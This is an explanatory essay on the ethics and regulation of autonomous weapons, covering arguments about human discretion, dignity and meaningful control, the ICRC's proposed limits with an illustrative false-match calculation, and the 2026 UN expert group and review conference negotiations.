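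A defender of the argument can answer that rules of engagement usually permit soldiers to fire without requiring it, so a soldier at the roadblock who sees a terrified family in the car can let it pass. Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky's *Programmed to Obey* (2025) develops this point into perhaps the strongest recent case against letting activation replace later human decisions. It argues that the law of war allows people to kill legitimate targets but does not oblige them to, and that the law depends on the human capacity to do better than it demands. This argument would apply even to a weapon that followed the law more reliably than soldiers do. The ICRC's 2018 report also notes that a person facing a combatant who fits the description can still decide not to attack.

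The same freedom allows soldiers to do worse than the law demands, out of fear or revenge, so anyone making this argument has to show that mercy is worth the crimes that might come with it. Designers could program a weapon to hold back in many cases where the law would let it strike, but they would have to think of those cases beforehand. A Harpy's programmers probably wouldn't include a radar crew that has stopped fighting to carry out its wounded while its transmitter is still running, though an officer watching might well spare the crew.

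Lieblich's argument depends heavily on the time between activation and impact. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but he thinks this hardly matters, because circumstances rarely change between firing and impact. By that reasoning, a loitering munition that strikes two minutes after launch is much closer to a shell than to a munition that circles all day. He concedes that mines may be objectionable for the same reason as autonomous weapons, but adds that a commander at least knows a mine cannot judge anything. With a weapon that seems intelligent, the commander may be tempted to leave the judgement to it.

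### The dignity objection

Some opponents would object to autonomous weapons even if somebody accepted full responsibility for every death. Christof Heyns, then a UN expert on unlawful killings, told the UN talks in 2016 that people "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons", in a passage the ICRC quotes. Pointing to the human who activated the weapon does not answer this objection, because Heyns (2017) assumes that a human activates it and is concerned that a computer then determines whom to strike and when.

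Sparrow (2016) makes the related argument in *Robots and respect* that these weapons fail to express respect for enemy soldiers. A reply with almost the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the contrast with accepted weapons "illusory", since someone killed in a barrage receives no individual consideration either.

The one real difference is that a shell kills whoever is near where it lands, while an autonomous weapon strikes because something about the target fits a description. Some people will find it more degrading to be killed for fitting a description than for being in the wrong place. But soldiers also choose targets by uniform and weapon. They differ from an autonomous weapon in being able to notice what the description leaves out, which makes the dignity objection very similar to the argument from discretion.

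Simpson and Müller expect the sense of insult to fade. They argue that convention largely determines what counts as disrespect, and give the example of supermarket self-checkouts, which customers disliked at first and then got used to. They may be right that the feeling will fade, but that wouldn't show it was mistaken, because people have also got used to degrading practices. The concern also isn't confined to people who know little about weapons. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey in which staff of the Dutch defence ministry were roughly as worried about human dignity as members of the American public.

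The objection is strongest against weapons that target people directly, which the ICRC wants to prohibit. When a Harpy kills a radar crew, by contrast, its software has classified the radar's signal and not the soldiers.

### Tracking and tracing

The arguments so far concern whether a person made the right kind of decision. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) consider what kind of control people need over a machine to be responsible for what it does. Campaigners and governments often use the phrase "meaningful human control" without defining it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person's presence is not enough, since an operator might press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

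Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from an account of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines and arrive at two necessary conditions for control.

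They call the first condition **tracking**. The whole system, people and machine together, must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One can test this by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. They give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Its results were good only because most of the wolves stood in snow. Because it was tracking the background, it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

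The second condition, **tracing**, is that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who designed or used the system and properly understood it. That person need not have been in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when the accident happens but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. A pilot must check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will allow safe decisions later, but if a mechanic hid a fault, responsibility traces back to the mechanic.

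Activation often satisfies the tracing condition. An officer who knows what a Harpy can do, knows the search area and orders the launch is a suitable person to answer for the result, but a technician who restarts a sentry gun after a power cut without knowing that it is in autonomous mode is not. Activation is therefore enough only if the person who switches on the weapon, or somebody else in the chain, understands what will probably follow.

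The tracking condition is harder to meet. The officer wants to destroy enemy radars but would not want to strike one beside a clinic. The Harpy would strike it anyway. But the system includes the officer as well as the weapon, and the officer's choices at activation can do some of the tracking that the weapon cannot. The officer can choose a stretch of desert with no clinics and limit the flight to one hour, so that the weapon's inability to take clinics into account does no harm.

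Whether the desert flight passes depends on which alternatives one has to consider. It passes if only likely changes count, but fails if one also has to ask what the Harpy would do if refugees happened to arrive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. Whoever sets it would still have to decide which alternatives count, which is the hardest question.

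Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account also conflicts with the agency argument about better machines. On their account, a munition that could recognise clinics, ambulances and surrendering soldiers would track human reasons more closely than a Harpy, even though nobody would have decided on any particular strike. Those reasons could be the designers' or legislators' rather than the officer's. On the agency argument, which requires a human decision about each killing, these improvements would make the weapon less dangerous but would not make up for the missing decision. Control does not guarantee a good purpose, they add, because a system can faithfully track bad aims.

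### One valley, four attacks

Suppose an enemy battery of self-propelled guns is in a valley. In the first case, a sniper watches a crew loading one of the guns and shoots the commander. In the second, a gunner ten kilometres away shells the grid square where an observer has just seen the battery. In the third, an officer releases a munition that searches the valley for ten minutes and dives on the first vehicle that matches the profile of a self-propelled gun. In the fourth, the officer releases a version of the same munition that can search for ten days.

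The sniper decides to kill a particular person and could spare him if he raised his hands, but the gunner makes no such decision because he does not know that the person exists. If the agency argument requires a decision about each person, the gunner's attack is also wrong under that argument, even though it involves no autonomous weapon.

With the ten-minute munition, the officer chooses a kind of object to attack instead of a point on the map. This is in some ways an improvement, because the munition passes over a shepherd's hut that the shells might have hit, and the officer knows almost as much about the valley as the gunner did. But there is a new risk that a tracked drilling rig might match the target profile and be attacked. People who object to a machine sorting its victims will see the change from a point to a kind of object as decisive. Sparrow's 2007 argument does not apply, because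 a munition that only matches shapes has no reasons of its own.

If the search lasts ten days, the machine, its target profile and its classification under the ICRC's definition all stay the same. But the two sides might agree to a ceasefire on the fourth day. On the seventh, a crew that wants to surrender might be sleeping beside its gun, and on the ninth a farmer might be towing an abandoned gun away for scrap. The officer's reasons for the attack were good on the first day but may no longer apply to anyone in the valley. The 2018 ICRC report draws a similar contrast between a ten-minute flight and two days of loitering. The discretion argument and the tracking condition are strongest when the search is long.

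The long delay does not excuse the officer. Anyone could foresee that a valley changes in ten days, so releasing the munition was reckless in the same way as drinking before driving. If the farmer dies, the officer is more to blame than one whose ten-minute munition hit a drilling rig that nobody could have known about. The officer has no justification for killing that farmer on that day.

Ten days would matter less over a remote stretch of sea where only warships sail, though a ceasefire could still end the reasons for attacking them. The officer could check new photographs each morning and renew the mission, with the munition set to disarm itself if no renewal arrived. The munition would still be an autonomous weapon, and its software would determine which gun to strike, but the officer's reasons for any strike would never be more than a day old.

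## Limits meant to keep the activation decision informed

An officer who has to renew a munition's mission every morning must look at the valley again each time. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons does not require daily renewal or any other limit. It covers both a Phalanx on the open sea and a drone that targets people in a city, and it prohibits neither. In an August 2026 paper for governments, the ICRC (2026) wrote that its aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons", only to prevent the use of the most unacceptable ones. It proposes separate rules to do this, and most of them depend on how much the person who activates a weapon can foresee.

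### The 2021 recommendations

From 2015 the ICRC called for international limits on autonomous weapons, but it left open whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. In May 2021 the ICRC decided that they should be binding, and made three recommendations:

- Prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
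- Prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.
- Restrict the rest by type of target, by the area, duration and scale of use, and by the situations in which armed forces may use them, and require effective human supervision.

The ICRC thinks that all autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable, so the first prohibition depends on the word "sufficiently", which the ICRC does not define. It does say that the prohibition would cover a weapon if an officer cannot reasonably anticipate what would trigger a strike. The officer then cannot limit the weapon's effects, and nobody can explain afterwards why it hit a particular person. This could happen because the software is opaque or changes its own targeting parameters during use. The prohibition probably would not cover a Harpy, since its crew knows which signals are in its library. The ICRC believes that existing law already forbids the worst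 of these weapons, and that a treaty would clarify which ones.

The second prohibition depends less on foresight, because the ethical objections behind it would remain even if an officer could foresee every death. In support of it, the ICRC cited the ban on anti-personnel mines as a precedent and said in 2021 that it knew of no autonomous weapons other than mines in use against people. Fedorov's statement that Ukrainian quadcopters killed soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024 weakens the argument based on current use, but the mine ban remains a precedent.

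The ICRC based the remaining restrictions on how armed forces already use weapons such as ships' guns. Limits on area, duration and number of strikes help users know enough about a place to be "reasonably certain upon launching the attack" that it will be lawful. They also leave less time for circumstances to change and make the weapon easier to supervise. Limiting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature also guards against such changes.

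Limits on the situations in which the weapon is used protect civilians who might trigger it or be near a real target. Armed forces can largely avoid both dangers by using the weapon on the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds, or inside a fenced compound. Supervision is the only measure on the list that can make up for something the user did not foresee.

### The 2020 report on human control

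The ICRC developed these proposals partly through a joint report with SIPRI, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, from June 2020. As Defina summarises it in her article for Grounded Curiosity, the report describes three kinds of control:

- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict its targets and tasks, the time and area in which it operates, and its effects. They also include deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms.
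- Controls on the environment keep the weapon away from civilians, or civilians away from the weapon, while it operates.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let the user supervise the weapon and intervene, and make its functioning predictable and transparent.

The report recommends combining these limits. Defina adds that users must understand both the weapon and where they are using it, and that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. A manufacturer can measure how often its software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, but cannot know how many buses will use a particular road on the day of the attack.

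### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. An officer plans to send a munition to watch a road for enemy troop carriers. On average, twelve civilian vehicles an hour use the road, and the munition's software wrongly matches 2% of them to its target profile. If the munition stays active for six hours, the expected number of false matches is

12 × 6 × 0.02 = 1.44

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.44), or about 76%. If the officer instead chooses a track with one civilian vehicle an hour and limits the flight to half an hour, the expected number falls to 0.01 and the chance to about 1%.

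The calculation assumes that vehicles arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the munition checks each one once, and that each has the same 2% chance of a false match. It also assumes that nobody stops the munition and that no real troop carrier draws the strike first. The figure of 1.44 is the number of matches rather than strikes, because a munition that explodes at the first match can hit only one vehicle.

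| Civilian vehicles per hour | Hours active | False-match rate | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 2% | 1.44 | 76% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 1 | 6 | 2% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 20% | 1.20 | 70% |

The risk depends on the product of traffic, duration and error rate, so choosing a road with half the traffic helps as much as halving the flight time. The last row shows what happens when the officer is wrong about the error rate. Suppose the officer cuts the flight over the busy road to half an hour, believing that this lowers the chance of a false match to 11%. If engineers measured the 2% error rate in clear weather, but the munition flies in fog and the rate there is 20%, the real chance is 70%, almost as high as for the six-hour flight. A diversion that sent 120 vehicles an hour down the road would have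 the same effect. In both cases the officer has kept to a strict time limit without knowing what the munition is likely to do.

Real errors may also cluster. If the software mistakes one model of bus for a troop carrier but identifies everything else correctly, an average error rate is of little use to the officer, and knowing when those buses run would help more.

Of the other limits, allowing only one strike caps the damage but leaves the 76% chance of a false match unchanged. A supervisor who could recognise and stop nine out of ten false matches in time would reduce the chance of a strike on one to about 13%.

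The law does not specify an acceptable percentage. At 76% the officer should expect a civilian vehicle to trigger the weapon, so by the ICRC's reasoning the attack would be indiscriminate. At 1%, whether the attack was lawful would depend largely on whether the officer could feasibly reduce the risk further.

### What the ICRC asked for in August 2026

Before the last session of the UN expert group, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft report a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027. The ICRC wanted to keep the description of the weapons in paragraph 25 and the prohibition on using them where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects. It also wanted to keep the measures for human judgement and control, and the requirements for predictability, reliability and realistic testing. The testing requirements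 would help an officer like the one in the example, who needs an error rate measured in conditions similar to those on the road.

The ICRC proposed adding two rules. The first would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, a limit it said had been in earlier drafts. The second would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted words closely follow existing treaty definitions of mines. This prohibition would not cover a Harpy, because its target profile describes a signal.

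The working paper also gave reasons for this prohibition that do not depend on what happens in battle. Police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire such weapons, and human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

In its December 2025 draft, the Group of Governmental Experts provisionally agreed that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that people use autonomous weapons lawfully. States should provide it through measures that included:

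- a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- safeguards against the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters;
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects".

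These measures resemble the ICRC's list, but "military objects" is looser than "military objectives by nature", and "should" makes them recommendations. They also set no maximum area or duration, which the ICRC acknowledged in the final session, according to a United Nations transcript. An armed force could therefore follow them and still fly the hypothetical munition for six hours, if it judged that duration safe.

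In that session the chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because it thought the old wording suggested that people must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. It argued that people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Pakistan objected that "control" alone might lead readers to think a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise recommended attaching "human" to both words.

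A more important dispute was whether a decision at activation is enough. The chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of an attack that the attack would be lawful. Norway read this as suggesting that a determination before activation would always be enough, although Article 57 can require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a state could meet the requirement by making such a determination in good faith, even if it could do little to constrain the weapon afterwards. Israel, by contrast, objected because it did not think the law requires a human determination for each use.

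Ireland proposed that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible for an air-defence weapon facing missiles only seconds away. Norway answered that people need this capacity only when the law requires them to make a judgement.

The control Norway would require depends on the weapon. A ship's crew could exercise control mostly by choosing when to switch the gun to automatic mode, but Norway would not accept a munition that circles for nine hours and cannot be recalled.

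The ICRC told the session that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Norway and Pakistan also accepted that constant direct control was unnecessary. Turkey also recorded its reading that the agreed text does not require such control. According to the United Nations transcript, it added that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. States that want a treaty disagree with the last point in particular.

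### What the September report kept and dropped

The group kept the reversed phrase in the report it adopted in September 2026. The following week, Italy said the report recognised that people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", according to a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting for the review conference. The group also kept some measures for maintaining human control, safeguards against bias and the rule that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The chair said the report required that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects.

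The report lost several limits, along with ethical considerations, in the final days. At the same meeting, Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted that it no longer referred to predictability, reliability and traceability. Brazil also said the report no longer recognised the prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. Norway regretted the loss of the requirement that a human authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and target parameters, and Ireland regretted the loss of the legal review of weapons after modification.

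The chair had already removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that armed forces cannot use lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript from 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" might weaken states' existing obligations.

A month earlier, the ICRC had called two of these provisions essential: the prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects and the requirement of predictability. It told the preparatory meeting that the report was a missed opportunity because it restated general rules without turning them into operational guidance. The prohibition on weapons that target people was also still outstanding. But leaving a rule out of a non-binding report does not repeal it, and Panama pointed out that nobody may interpret the elements in a way that conflicts with existing law, including the prohibition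 on indiscriminate weapons.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the United Nations preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It considered human control important but wanted each state to choose its own methods. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reported for Reuters that the United States also opposes new binding rules because it considers existing law sufficient. Israel took the same view in the expert group, arguing that ideas such as human control can help armed forces obey the law but are not themselves legal rules.

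These governments are right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. The ICRC supports their argument by saying that the duty to control a weapon's effects already follows from existing rules. If so, it is fair to ask what a treaty would add.

The ICRC answers that new rules are needed to specify how the law applies to these weapons and to address ethical and humanitarian concerns that the law does not cover. Specification is needed because Sari and the ICRC disagree about whether Article 57 allows people to finish verifying a target before activation. Two armed forces could therefore both intend to obey the law and still give their officers different instructions. Austria warned the preparatory meeting that such differing national interpretations could undermine the law. A treaty would not necessarily remove the disagreement, however, if it used terms as vague as "context-appropriate".

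A prohibition on using autonomous weapons to target people would add more, because existing law does not contain one. Those who say existing law is enough are arguing that such weapons should remain lawful when their users can meet the general rules. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using them against people would not create a significant risk of violations.

Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm done in war. The ICRC rejects the usual argument for this, which compares machines with fallible humans. It says we should instead compare people who choose their targets with people who activate a weapon without choosing its targets, because the second group has more trouble anticipating the effects. This is a better comparison, but it does not prove that autonomous weapons always do more harm. For example, an autonomous interceptor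 used over empty sea may result in fewer deaths than a slower weapon that lets a missile through.

Singapore shares the hope for binding rules but doubts that a treaty would be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out of it. Waiting for those states, however, may give armed forces time to build up weapons and habits that are harder to change later.

### The November 2026 review conference

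States took up these disagreements again at the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press, which drew on Reuters. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the ICRC wanted states to draft the rules within a year.

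The conference instead gave the Group of Governmental Experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. Anews reports that the group can recommend a binding protocol. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes the outcome as an agreement to open formal negotiations, while Khaama Press says states failed to agree on negotiating a treaty. The accounts differ mostly in what they call a negotiation. The group must now produce an instrument, which goes further than another round of discussion, but states have not committed to making it binding.

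Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. It again asked for bans on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people, and for restrictions on the rest. It also cited a resolution that a committee of the UN General Assembly approved in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

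The expert group had recommended that the conference endorse the elements it agreed in September. Neither Anews nor the other three accounts mention an endorsement, so it is unclear whether the conference gave one. An endorsement would make it harder for a government to reopen the description of the weapons or the wording on human judgement. Either way, the group still works by consensus, so the limits dropped in September can return only if the governments that resisted them stop objecting.
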